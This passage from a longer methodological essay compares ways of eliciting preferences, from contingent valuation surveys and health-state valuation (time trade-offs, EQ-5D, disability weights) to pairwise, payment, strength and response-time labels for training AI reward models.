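The Norfolk Broads are a wetland in eastern England at risk of flooding from the North Sea. Bateman, Langford and colleagues (1995), in *Elicitation and truncation effects in contingent valuation studies*, report nearly 2,900 interviews held there in August and September 1991. One group said how much more tax they would pay over the coming year to prevent flooding. Their answers to this open-ended question are indifference adjustments in money. The other group said whether they would pay one particular amount, which the researchers drew at random from eight between £1 and £500. Each yes or no is a pairwise comparison between protected Broads with the tax and flooded Broads without it. Economists call both kinds of survey contingent valuation.

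| | Open-ended question | Yes or no to one amount |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 862 | 2,070 |
| Refused to pay anything | 15% | 12% |
| Reported average | £67 | £144 |
| 95% confidence interval | £60 to £75 | £75 to £261 |

Few people objected to the exercise itself. Across the two groups, only 30 people said they wouldn't pay because they refused to put a value on the Broads, and 16 open-ended questionnaires were incomplete. People who wouldn't pay more often mentioned their income or said that someone else, such as the government, should pay.

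Open-ended answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of £114 and a maximum of £1,250. Leaving out the highest 5% lowers the average from £67 to £47. In the yes-or-no format nobody stated an amount, so the analyst has to infer the spread from how quickly the share of yeses falls as the price rises.

That inference depends heavily on the curve the analyst fits. Bateman and colleagues got £144 from a log-logistic curve, £112 when they cut the same curve off at £500, and £238 to £256 from an ordinary logistic curve. The log-logistic equation they published has such a thick upper tail that its average is infinite, and £144 is almost exactly its median. Medians are safer to compare because they don't depend on the tail. If the 12% who refused to pay anything count as zero, the equation gives a median of about £110, compared with £30 for the open-ended answers.

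So the results from the two formats differed by more than the reported averages suggest. The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, because they waited for the first 427 open-ended answers before choosing the prices for the yes-or-no question. Visitors later in the summer may have been somewhat more generous, but they were very unlikely to be three or four times as generous.

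### The argument for a vote

Economists prefer the yes-or-no question mainly because it gives people less reason to misstate what they want. Suppose a council will protect a wetland and charge every household £50 if a majority votes for the plan. A resident who values the wetland at £80 gains £30 if the plan passes, so she should vote yes. If she values it at £30, she should vote no. Her vote can affect whether the plan passes but not the size of the charge, so she can't gain by lying.

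An open-ended question lacks this protection. If she expects the council to charge her whatever she states, she has a reason to say £10 and let others pay. If she expects it to build the defences when the average answer is high enough, and doubts she will have to pay her own figure, she has a reason to say £500. The York experiment removed both temptations because participants' own figures didn't set the price they paid, but a survey about a wetland can't easily do the same.

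*Consequentiality, Elicitation Formats, and the Willingness-To-Pay for Green Electricity* (Andor, Frondel and Horvath, 2020) summarises the conditions for honest voting that Carson and Groves set out in 2007. The government must be able to provide the good and make everyone pay, the question must concern only one project, and respondents must believe that their answers might influence the decision. The argument rests on a theorem from the 1970s by Gibbard and Satterthwaite. It shows that when a question has more than two possible answers, no format can make honesty the best strategy for everyone unless the analyst assumes limits on what people want.

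The argument gained official support after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, when American courts needed a value for the environmental damage. In 1993, a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government to frame the question as a vote on a tax. It recommended surveying at least 1,000 people, preferably face to face, letting them decline to answer and asking them to explain their vote. The panel also wanted surveys to err on the low side, yet the voting format gave the higher value in Norfolk.

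Economists still largely follow this advice. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, call the single yes-or-no question the field's "gold standard" and cite best-practice recommendations from 2017 that endorse it. They also show that its results are often imprecise.

### How little a single vote reveals

Whitehead and colleagues reanalysed 120 sets of yes-or-no answers from 51 articles. The sets averaged 433 respondents, seven prices and about 71 people per price. With so few people per price, chance can make a higher price look more popular than a lower one. If 50% of the population would accept one price and 45% would accept the next higher price, samples of 71 show the wrong order about 28% of the time. In the 120 sets, 22% of the comparisons between prices had the wrong order.

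On average, 23% of respondents still said yes at about the highest price, so the data also don't show how much more they would have paid. Analysts fill this gap with an assumption about the curve, as in Norfolk. At the lower end, a standard formula gives a negative average value if fewer than half of respondents would accept even a price of zero, which happened in about 18% of the sets. When Whitehead and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by simulation, 44% of the positive averages from that formula had an interval that included zero.

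This imprecision can hide differences that a survey was designed to detect. The articles provided 52 tests where theory predicts the direction of a difference. For example, people should pay more to avoid a larger health risk. With a common formula that excludes negative values, 37% of the tests showed a difference at the 90% confidence level. With a method that joins the observed shares with straight lines, 73% did, but Whitehead and colleagues warn against relying on this method alone because its small standard errors may be misleading.

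Two common ways of calculating the confidence interval gave different widths in small samples. By the paper's estimates, they would agree at about 1,100 respondents for one formula and 1,900 for another. The 1993 panel's minimum of 1,000 therefore seems reasonable, though the average data set had fewer than half that many respondents.

### Asking about a second price

A follow-up question is a cheaper remedy. *Statistical Efficiency of Double-Bounded Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation* (Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen, 1991) proposed asking about a higher price after a yes and a lower one after a no, as in the first two steps of a bisection. It proved that the second answer makes the estimates more precise in large samples, and found a "very substantial" gain in a survey of Californians about wetlands in the San Joaquin Valley. *Willingness to Pay to Protect Wetlands and Reduce Wildlife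 Contamination* (Loomis, Hanemann and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey about the same valley in which interviewers reached 1,573 households and completed 803 interviews.

Cooper, Hanemann and Signorello (2001), in *One-and-One-Half Bound Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, give theoretical figures for the gain when people's values follow a logistic curve and the researcher picks the best possible prices. They measure precision by the determinant of the information matrix, which combines how well the data locate the middle of the curve and how well they show its spread. The determinant grows with the square of the sample size, so its square root shows how many more respondents a single-price survey would need:

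| Question | Determinant, relative to one price | Sample needed with one price to match 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| One price | 1 | 1,000 |
| Two prices | 5.6 | 2,400 |
| Exact amount | 9.4 | 3,100 |

The last row gives the same measure for honest open-ended answers from the same distribution. A follow-up price therefore provides much of the information that an exact amount would, and Cooper and colleagues say that it added virtually nothing to the cost of the 1991 survey. Even exact amounts reduce the sample size needed by much less than the tenfold saving that Sriwastava and Reichert simulated. But these figures assume ideal prices, which a researcher can choose only if they already know the curve. The second question helps more when prices are badly chosen, as in the 1991 survey, where the opening prices turned out to be far from the best ones.

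The drawback is that the second answers tend to imply a lower value than the first. Cooper and colleagues review several explanations. Someone who has agreed to £50 may see £100 as an unfair increase, and someone who has rejected £50 may suspect that £25 buys an inferior version. A second price can also turn the question into a negotiation, in which respondents gain by saying no.

Opening prices can influence later answers too. In Norfolk, people who had answered the yes-or-no question then faced two more prices, each double or half the previous one, and stated the most they would pay. The average was £75, close to the open-ended group's £67, but people's answers depended on the interviewer's opening price. According to the equation Bateman and colleagues fitted, doubling the opening price raised the final amount by about 30%, and starting at £100 instead of £10 more than doubled it. Since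 the researchers drew the opening prices at random, differences between people can't explain this.

Cooper and colleagues suspect that answers are inconsistent because the second price surprises people, and suggest telling them at the start that the cost lies between, for example, £50 and £100. The interviewer picks one of the two prices at random and asks about the other only if the first answer doesn't settle it. A person who rejects £50, for instance, isn't asked about £100. This design achieves 68% of the gain in the determinant that a full follow-up provides. In an Italian survey that used both designs, it gave more consistent answers and more precise estimates, despite asking fewer questions.

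Surveys can also ask each person to vote on a series of different programmes. Whitehead and colleagues regard this as a useful alternative and cite theory that people have reason to answer honestly if they treat each vote as independent. They accept that asking about a second price for the same programme makes estimates more precise but risks biasing them.

### Do respondents believe that their vote counts?

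The incentive argument doesn't cover people who think nobody will read the survey. Andor and colleagues examined this in 2015 with 6,092 German households. All German households paid a levy of 6.17 cents per kilowatt hour to support green electricity. The researchers asked some households, chosen at random, whether they would accept an increase of 1, 2 or 4 cents, and asked others for the largest increase they would accept. Afterwards, everyone rated how likely such surveys were to influence policy.

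The table counts an open-ended answer as a yes if it was at least as large as the increase:

| Increase in the levy | Influence very unlikely: yes or no | Influence very unlikely: open-ended | Some chance of influence: yes or no | Some chance of influence: open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 32% | 53% | 67% | 82% |
| 2 cents | 22% | 43% | 61% | 67% |
| 4 cents | 13% | 23% | 49% | 41% |

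Here the open-ended question mostly gave the higher values, the opposite of Norfolk and of most earlier studies. One possible reason is that everyone had just read what the levy was, which may have made a few cents more seem normal. The open-ended answers, some of them extreme, had a median of 2 cents, an average of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 22.3. A single answer of 1,000 cents accounts for about 70% of the variance, so the standard deviation is a poor measure of how precisely most people answered.

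Andor and colleagues emphasise that the formats agreed better among people who saw some chance of influence. Averaged over all three increases, support differed between the formats by 18 percentage points among those who saw almost no chance and by 4 points among the rest. Part of this improvement comes from averaging, because in the second group the open-ended question gave more support for an increase of 1 cent and less for one of 4 cents, and these differences partly cancel.

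The comparison also doesn't prove that belief changes answers, because people who trust the government may also like green electricity more. To change belief directly, the researchers told a random half of the households that policymakers would see the results. This raised the share who saw some chance of influence by only about three percentage points, too little for a strong test.

People may also vote on a different proposal from the one in the question. A respondent who reads "£50" but expects the bill to reach £100 is voting on £100. In *Subjective perceptions about benefit and cost levels in contingent valuation*, estimates of what people would pay for wetlands were up to 61% higher or 82% lower when respondents assumed different costs or benefits from those in the scenario. A yes-or-no question can therefore remove the reason to lie, but it doesn't ensure that people answer the question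 they were asked. Andor and colleagues note that Vossler and Holladay have since worked out conditions under which respondents also do best by answering open-ended questions honestly.

### Years of life as the measuring good

Health researchers mostly need a value for a state of health, not a price. They use it to calculate quality-adjusted life years, in which a year of full health counts as 1 and death as 0. A health service can use these to compare a drug that extends life with one that relieves pain.

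In a time trade-off, a person who considers ten years with a chronic illness as good as seven years in full health values a year with the illness at 7/10, or 0.7. A treatment that raises this value to 0.9 for five years gains one quality-adjusted life year.

Some health states seem so bad that people may prefer no years at all to ten years in them. In such cases, researchers put ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. If a person finds these 20 years as good as six healthy years, the value $v$ of the bad state satisfies $10 + 10v = 6$, so $v = -0.4$.

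The calculation assumes that every year counts the same. If a person cares 5% less about each successive year, the first seven years account for about 75% of the value of all ten, so her answer of seven years implies a value of 0.75 instead of 0.7.

### Why health-state choices lack a zero

A discrete choice experiment is a series of choices like the one between the two laptops. In a health survey, respondents might choose between severe pain with no trouble walking and mild pain with a lot of trouble walking. They don't have to think about death or work out a number of years, which makes the task easier to explain.

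If the options include neither duration nor death, however, the choices can't provide the values a health service needs. Suppose they show that state X is one unit of noise worse than full health and state Y is two units worse. If one unit equals 0.2 on the scale from death (0) to full health (1), X is worth 0.8 and Y 0.6. If one unit equals 0.6, X is worth 0.4 and Y −0.2. Both versions predict the same choices, but curing someone of Y for ten years gains 4 quality-adjusted life years in the first and 12 in the second.

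Adding duration to the options solves the problem. Suppose the choices show that each extra year in full health raises an option's attractiveness by 0.5 units of noise, and each extra year in state X raises it by 0.35. Dividing 0.35 by 0.5 cancels the unit and gives X a value of 0.7. Zero years of life provide the zero point. A researcher can also include immediate death as an option, or ask a few time trade-off questions and rescale the choice results to fit the answers.

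### Combining the formats in EQ-5D surveys

EQ-5D is a widely used health questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its newer version has five levels for each of these, which makes 3,125 possible health states. To measure how a country's population values these states, researchers commonly follow a protocol from the EuroQol Group, which maintains the questionnaire. Trained interviewers use a computer to question about 1,000 adults. Each person completes ten time trade-offs and seven choices between pairs of states, which are described without saying how long they last.

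The time trade-offs cover 86 health states, so each state gets about 116 answers on average. If the answers for a state have a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin of error for their average is about 0.09. A statistical model then uses all the answers to estimate values for the states that nobody valued.

Many national teams fit one model to both kinds of answer. A time trade-off gives a state's value $v$ plus an error, while the chance of choosing state A over state B is

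$$P(\text{A chosen}) = F\big(\theta\,[v(A)-v(B)]\big)$$

The number $\theta$ converts values into units of noise. The time trade-offs fix the scale of the values, and the choices help to estimate the differences between states. An analyst can't compare the precision of the trade-offs and the choices until both are on the same scale.

The combined model gives narrower confidence intervals because it uses more answers, but the added precision is useful only if both formats reflect the same values. If the formats produce different rankings of treatments, as they did in Murcia, the combined estimates are a compromise between them, and the narrow intervals don't show the disagreement. Analysts should therefore also fit each format separately and check whether the differences between states remain proportional.

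### Making choices easier to answer

Choices also suit online surveys, where no interviewer can help. Bliemer and Rose advise using few options and features in such surveys, because respondents may be less engaged. But health researchers can't shorten EQ-5D without changing what they measure.

Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, tried to make the choices easier instead. They recruited 3,320 Dutch adults online and asked each for 21 choices between EQ-5D states. At random, some people saw pairs in which three of the five dimensions were the same for both states, and some saw the levels in shades of purple:

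| Design | Dropped out during the choices |
|---|---|
| No planned overlap, no colour | 13.7% |
| No planned overlap, shades of purple | 9.8% |
| Three dimensions equal, no colour | 9.6% |
| Three dimensions equal, differences highlighted | 8.2% |
| Three dimensions equal, shades of purple | 7.3% |

Making three dimensions equal also made choices 30% more consistent, and adding colour raised this to more than 60%. Consistency is measured as the inverse of the noise's standard deviation, so a 60% increase means that the standard deviation fell by almost 40%. A choice between nearly equal states then gives about 2.6 times as much information, according to the Fisher information formulas. The drawback of equal dimensions is that a choice gives no information about a dimension on which the two states are the same. Jonker and colleagues present this as a trade-off between questions that would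 be informative if people answered perfectly and questions that people can answer well.

Dropout affects the makeup of a sample as well as its size. In the plain design, 55% of those who dropped out had a low level of education, compared with 32% of those who finished. The people who found the task hardest were therefore underrepresented in the results.

### How disability weights moved to comparisons

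The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much healthy life the world loses to each disease and injury, stopped using adjustments as its main format. It needs a disability weight for every condition, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. In the 1990s, small panels of health professionals set the weights with person trade-offs. A panel might say that giving 2,000 blind people an extra year of life was as good as giving 1,000 healthy people an extra year, which implies a weight for blindness of 1 − 1,000/2,000, or 0.5.

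Critics objected that the question made people treat a blind person's life as less worth extending. They also doubted that a few professionals could represent the world's population, and the question was too difficult for people with little schooling. The study therefore switched to pairwise comparisons for its 2010 edition. Respondents heard short descriptions of two people and said which was healthier. About 14,000 people took part in household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and more than 16,000 answered online. Together the surveys covered 220 health states.

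The comparisons gave distances between conditions in units of noise, with no fixed points for full health and death. To convert these distances into weights between 0 (full health) and 1 (death), the researchers asked some online respondents to compare two health programmes. One saved 1,000 people from a rapidly fatal illness, and the other prevented a lifelong but nonfatal condition in a larger number of people. If respondents split evenly when the larger number is 2,000, the condition counts as half as bad as death, so its weight is 0.5.

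The study still relied on a trade-off between numbers of people, but respondents now made a choice instead of giving a number. The new question was also less offensive, because it was about preventing a condition rather than whose life to extend. However, a judgement about who is healthier is not a preference. Someone might consider a deaf person healthier than a person with back pain and still prefer back pain to deafness.

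### What surveys and laboratories can each measure

Large surveys reach people who seldom take part in laboratory experiments, and they cover goods that no laboratory can provide. They also show things that the York study could not have shown with its 24 participants, such as how many people refuse to name an amount, who gives up halfway, and how answers differ between people who trust the government and those who don't.

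But in most of these surveys, people answer each valuation question only once. The spread of amounts in Norfolk therefore mixes response noise with real disagreement, differences in income and strategic answers. Income, membership of an environmental group and a liking for the scenery together explained only 5% of the variation in the open-ended amounts (on a logarithmic scale). The rest could be noise, or tastes that the questionnaire didn't cover. Separating these requires repeating the questions, which is easier in a laboratory.

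*Which response format reveals the truth about donations to a public good?* (1996) compared both formats with actual and hypothetical payments, and found that the format mattered far more when the payments were hypothetical. Some of the disagreement between formats in surveys may therefore disappear when people have to pay. Donations are voluntary, though, so this experiment doesn't test the argument for voting on a compulsory tax.

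Andor and colleagues describe a study by Vossler and Watson that compared survey answers with a real referendum on the same issue. Among respondents who thought that the survey could influence policy, the hypothetical answers showed no bias. This strongly supports the yes-or-no question, but a referendum shows only how many people accept one price, so it can't check the largest amount that any of them would have paid.

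## Preference labels for training AI models

Health surveys collect about a hundred answers on each health state, so analysts can average out much of the noise. AI developers work with many more options. Their data sets contain pairs of responses to thousands of prompts (users' questions or requests), usually with only one comparison per pair.

### How comparisons train a model

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses from a language model, and picks the better response. Developers use these picks to train a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score $r$. Liu and colleagues describe how developers often build one: they take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it to make the following loss as small as possible:

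$$\text{loss} = -\log F\big(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

Here $F$ is the logistic curve. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. They add a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because the chatbot could otherwise exploit the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves.

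Comparisons became standard partly because people find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that comparisons are simple and fit naturally into models of choice. According to Whitfill and Slocum, researchers also avoided numerical answers, expecting them to be noisy, tiring to give and hard to calibrate across people. A 2025 textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that even when annotators say how much better a response is, developers usually keep only the direction of the preference.

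### Asking labellers what a better response is worth

Whitfill and Slocum think AI developers are collecting the wrong kind of preference data. In a pairwise comparison, correcting dangerous medical advice and correcting a spelling mistake each count as one win, so training a chatbot on wins does not teach it to prioritize the medical correction.

They hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, to judge over 25,000 pairs of responses from public data sets. For each pair, the labeller marked the better response and stated the most they would spend to get it instead of the other. One labeller would spend up to 6.34 to get an explanation of common data structures instead of a response that contained only a spreadsheet error. In another pair, a labeller would spend up to 0.13 to get a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family". The labellers'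 informal impression was that naming an amount made each item take roughly 6 to 10% longer. This is plausible, since both formats require reading two responses, but it is not a measurement.

To train on these amounts, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the usual loss with a squared error, where $w$ is the stated payment:

$$\text{loss} = \big(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}} - w\big)^2$$

Their first experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could also say which model they preferred overall. With so few prompts, binary training selects the model that wins at least two of them, while payment training adds up the amounts and selects the model with the higher total. If a labeller would pay $5 for the first model's response to one prompt and $1 for the second model's response to each of the others, binary training selects the second model and payment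 training selects the first.

Payment training selected the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and binary training did so in 83.3%. The difference comes entirely from 48 cases in which the methods selected different models. The reported percentages imply that payment training selected the preferred model in 32 of these and binary training in four, while the labeller had no preference in the other 12. This is good evidence that people's stated amounts agree with their overall choices. But Whitfill and Slocum didn't train a full language model, and they chose this version of the experiment after trying several in a pilot, which may make the effect look larger than it is.

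In their second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a small language model on simulated labels from a reward model. The trained model's average score was 50% higher when the labels gave the exact gap between two responses than when they gave only the winner. Training on gaps also did better after 2,000 steps than training on binary labels after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that payment labels would be worth collecting even if developers could afford only a tenth as many of them as binary labels. However, the simulated labels contained no noise, and no labeller can state a gap exactly. The lack of noise also put binary labels at a disadvantage, because choice frequencies reveal the size of a preference only if answers vary.

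The third experiment used the real labels to train the same kind of language model:

| Measure | Binary labels | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, for pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
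| The same, for pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Payments did better than binary labels where more was at stake, as intended, but worse on style. A developer who cares about substance may accept this trade-off, though it is a drawback for anyone who wants a chatbot to write well.

These results are weaker evidence than those of the first experiment. Guessing would rank half the pairs correctly, so neither model had learned much about which response people preferred. The figures also changed a lot with a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. With a looser setting, the model trained on binary labels ranked 50% of pairs correctly and the one trained on payments ranked 65%. With a tighter setting, both ranked only 34% correctly, worse than guessing. Whitfill and Slocum report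 significance tests only for the first experiment. If Arena-Hard had 500 prompts, for example, the two win rates would be 19 and about 30 wins, and chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight.

### What the payment data don't establish

Whitfill and Slocum also report that the model trained on payments predicted held-out payments with a 56% lower mean squared error than the model trained on binary labels. They take this as a sign that the payments contain real information. But only the first model was trained to predict payments, so the test favours it.

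The improvement could occur even if the payments were pure noise. Suppose they average zero, counting a payment for the second response as negative, and have a variance of 1. A model trained on them learns to predict zero every time, so its mean squared error is 1. If the other model's predictions have the same mean and variance but are unrelated to the payments, its error is 2. The first model's error is 50% lower, although it has learned nothing about any pair.

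Whitfill and Slocum also argue against the Bradley-Terry model on the grounds that the payments cluster more tightly around the middle than they would under a logistic distribution. However, the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in repeated answers about one pair, not for how the gaps vary from pair to pair, so this evidence doesn't contradict it.

The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and real payments, but labellers have little practice pricing a single chatbot response. Real payments are easier to arrange for a whole chatbot. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked participants for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random, and participants who had bid at least its cost got access at that cost. This method rewards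 honest bids, but the bids don't show which responses made an assistant valuable.

The most important missing figure is the noise ratio. In the training data, each pair had one labeller, and Whitfill and Slocum don't report asking anyone for the same amount twice. On a small separate set, labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

People don't agree with themselves much more often than they agree with each other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. If every pair were equally difficult and nobody declared a tie, people would pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, which implies a preference gap of about 0.84 units of noise. At that gap, an adjustment gives as much information as two comparisons if its noise ratio is one, but only half as much as one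 comparison if the ratio is two. For typical pairs of responses, the case for payments therefore depends heavily on the noise ratio, which nobody has measured.

### Does the proof concern the answers or the pairs?

Whitfill and Slocum support their experiments with a proof that no algorithm can always find the best model from binary comparisons alone. Suppose chatbot 1 gives the correct dose of a medicine but writes a clumsy cover letter, while chatbot 2 gets the dose wrong but writes a good letter. One developer cares more about the dose and another more about the letter. Both prefer the correct dose to the wrong one and the good letter to the clumsy one, so their comparisons within each prompt are identical. An algorithm that uses only these comparisons must recommend the same chatbot to both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

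The proof is valid, but it covers only comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. A different either-or question would distinguish the developers immediately: would they rather have the chatbot that gets the dose right or the one that writes the better letter? Whitfill and Slocum ask this kind of question in their first experiment to find out which model the labeller really prefers.

Adding money to the comparison would work too. A labeller could choose between the correct dose and the wrong dose plus $5, and a few adaptive comparisons would bracket the size of the gap. Using the same amounts for the letter would put both gaps on one scale.

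Like the original comparisons, adjustments can't be used to compare improvements across prompts if they are measured in something whose value depends on the prompt. Suppose each labeller states how many spelling mistakes would make the better response only as good as the other. If spelling matters more in a cover letter than in medical advice, two mistakes in one can't be compared with two in the other. Payments avoid this because a dollar is worth the same whatever the prompt. The theorem therefore shows that developers need some way to compare improvements across prompts, and both formats can provide one.

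*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) collected comparisons across prompts by showing annotators two instructions, each with its own response, and asking which response was better for its instruction. But a perfect answer to a trivial question would beat a slightly flawed answer to an important one, so this wording can't distinguish between the two developers. Distinguishing between them would require asking which improvement matters more.

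*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested two data sets and six language models and found that comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within prompts. The advantage was greatest when the responses to each prompt were very similar, so some of the advantage may come from larger differences between the options rather than from learning which prompts matter. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that comparisons across prompts make sense only if people judge all responses on a single scale of value.

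Payments still have a practical advantage. To compare two improvements directly, an annotator has to read two prompts and four responses. To state an amount, the annotator reads one prompt and two responses and adds one number, which the developer can use to compare that improvement with every other one in the data set. This saves effort, but it is useful only if the amounts are reliable enough.

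### Strength ratings

Strength ratings ask less of annotators than payments do. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) gives a formula for the Fisher information in a rating with any number of categories. It concerns ratings of single items, but the same mathematics applies to a preference gap. Suppose annotators can choose "slightly" or "much" better in either direction, and "much" begins at 1.5 units of noise. The table compares each format with an adjustment that has a noise ratio of one:

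| Preference gap in units of noise | Pairwise comparison | Strength rating | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 84% | 100% |
| 2 | 13% | 62% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 5% | 100% |

At moderate gaps, a strength rating recovers much of the information that a comparison loses. At very large gaps, nearly every answer is "much better", so the rating also provides little information. The table assumes that the developer knows how large a gap must be for people to answer "much better", and that this threshold is the same for everyone.

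Developers have used these ratings in several ways. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference in scores, which was larger for stronger preferences:

$$\text{loss} = -\log F\big(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}} - m\big)$$

One version set $m$ to 3 for "significantly better" and to 0 for "negligibly better". The textbook reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains diminished after scaling. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) also found a gain of only about one percentage point in accuracy, with strength labels from GPT-4 rather than from people.

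Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose these margins by intuition. Their method estimates from the data where each category begins. They tested it with three language models, two sets of human strength ratings and two benchmarks. Their main version had the highest average score in seven of the 12 combinations. Older ways of using strength ratings scored highest in four, and another version of the new method in one. This advantage is modest, and the tests don't show whether strength ratings help, because every method used them.

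Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method with plain binary training, using one language model and one set of ratings. Their method made 282 errors on the benchmark, compared with 433 for binary training, and its errors were much smaller. On test data, it predicted people's seven-point ratings to within one level 72.5% of the time. The results are encouraging, but a single comparison can't show how large the benefit would be for other models or annotators.

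The ratings vary in quality. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found "slightly better" answers so inconsistent over three days that it tested its models only on pairs marked "much better". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that when several annotators agreed on a response, another annotator was more likely to agree with them if their ratings were stronger. The ratings therefore contain some information about strength. But the paper points out that this doesn't show whether the levels are equally spaced, or whether a strong rating reflects a larger difference in value or just one that is easier to see.

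Scores for single responses are noisy as well. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people rate chatbot responses on a slider from 1 to 100. For written responses, the reliability of one person's rating was 0.24, so about a quarter of the variation came from differences between the responses. Averaging about nine people's ratings raised the reliability to 0.74. Part of the remaining variation is real disagreement between raters, and scoring a response is a different task from making an indifference adjustment. Still, the result suggests that developers shouldn't rely on one labeller per item without checking how reliable the labels are.

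Scores can still add information to comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) trained a reward model first on ratings of single responses and then on comparisons, and concluded from the model's performance that the two kinds of label contained complementary information.

### Inferring strength from speed and agreement

Developers could also infer the strength of a preference from how quickly an annotator decides or how closely several annotators agree, without asking annotators to rate it. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train reward models on such clues.

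The main difficulty in using response times to measure strength of preference is that they also depend on other things, such as the annotator's speed and the length of the texts. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within groups where they should be comparable, for example among one annotator's answers. It also uses only the order of the times, which limits the effect of a single answer interrupted by a phone call.

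Suppose an annotator took 5 seconds over one pair and 12 over another. The target ranking is then the fast pair, the slow pair and a reference point fixed at zero. The method treats the ranking as a series of picks, in which the probability of each pick is proportional to the exponential of the predicted gap. If the reward model predicts a gap of 2 for the fast pair and 1 for the slow one, the probability of the target ranking is

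$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+1}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+1} \approx 0.49$$

If the predicted gaps were reversed, the probability would be only 0.22. Training raises this probability, which pushes the reward model towards predicting larger gaps for faster choices. The reference point keeps the predicted reward of the preferred response above that of the other response. With only one pair in a group, the method is the same as ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

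In simulations where response times reflected strength of preference, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83% as much data as binary training to reach the same accuracy. Its advantage was smallest when the times were noisiest.

Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, a data set with 227 annotators and four judgements per pair, and measured success on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Ranking pairs by how much the four annotators agreed raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over binary training, and matched the binary result with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times performed poorly.

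Response times may have failed because annotators in MultiPref also had to rate strength, judge several qualities and explain their choices, so the recorded time covered much more than the decision. Measuring agreement requires no new judgements if a data set already has four per pair, but a developer who has only one would need to collect three more. Agreement can also mislead, as Whitfill and Slocum describe, because everyone may prefer the response without a spelling mistake even though nobody cares much about the mistake.

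*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) instead uses a training loss designed so that small errors in the model of response times don't bias the learned rewards. This probably doesn't help when the recorded times mostly measure how long annotators spent writing explanations.

### Response times when annotators disagree

Response times could also help when annotators want different things. Suppose 60% of them prefer response A by 1 unit and 40% prefer response B by 3 units, so that on average B is preferred by 0.6 units. Under the usual model of decision time, with an evidence threshold of 1, A would win about 53% of comparisons. Collecting more binary labels would not correct this error. But picks of B would take about half as long on average as picks of A, which shows that the people who prefer B care more.

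*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that weighting each choice by a suitable function of its response time recovers the average preference, even if every annotator answers only once. The proof assumes that all annotators need the same amount of evidence before deciding, because otherwise a hasty annotator would look like one with strong preferences.

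Echenique and colleagues tested the method on choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The estimated direction of the average preference was about 3.6 degrees from the target with response times and about 6.5 degrees with choices alone. Both errors are small. Reading two long chatbot responses also takes far longer than reading two amounts of money. They note that standard AI data sets don't record response times yet, so testing the method on chatbot responses will require new data.

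### Checking whether a model has learned strength

Most tests of reward models check only whether the better response gets the higher score, so they can miss lost information about how strong a preference is. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models after randomly swapping some of the preferred and rejected responses. For the smaller of two models, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average difference in scores, but accuracy was still above 61% with 30% of the labels swapped.

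Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring preference strength separately, by correlating the sizes of the predicted and true gaps and ignoring their direction. A researcher knows the true gaps in a simulation but needs another measure of them when working with real annotators. Averaged willingness to pay is one candidate. A developer could train on ordinary comparisons and collect repeated payment judgements for a few hundred test pairs. The repeated answers would also provide the missing noise ratio.

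## What an answer costs and when an adjustment pays for itself

An AI developer who wants payment judgements for a few hundred test pairs needs little more than extra labelling time. Health researchers, by contrast, often pay for recruitment, gift cards and trained interviewers before anyone answers a question. Whether the extra detail in an adjustment is worth paying for depends on these costs and on response noise.

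### Time, training and interviewers

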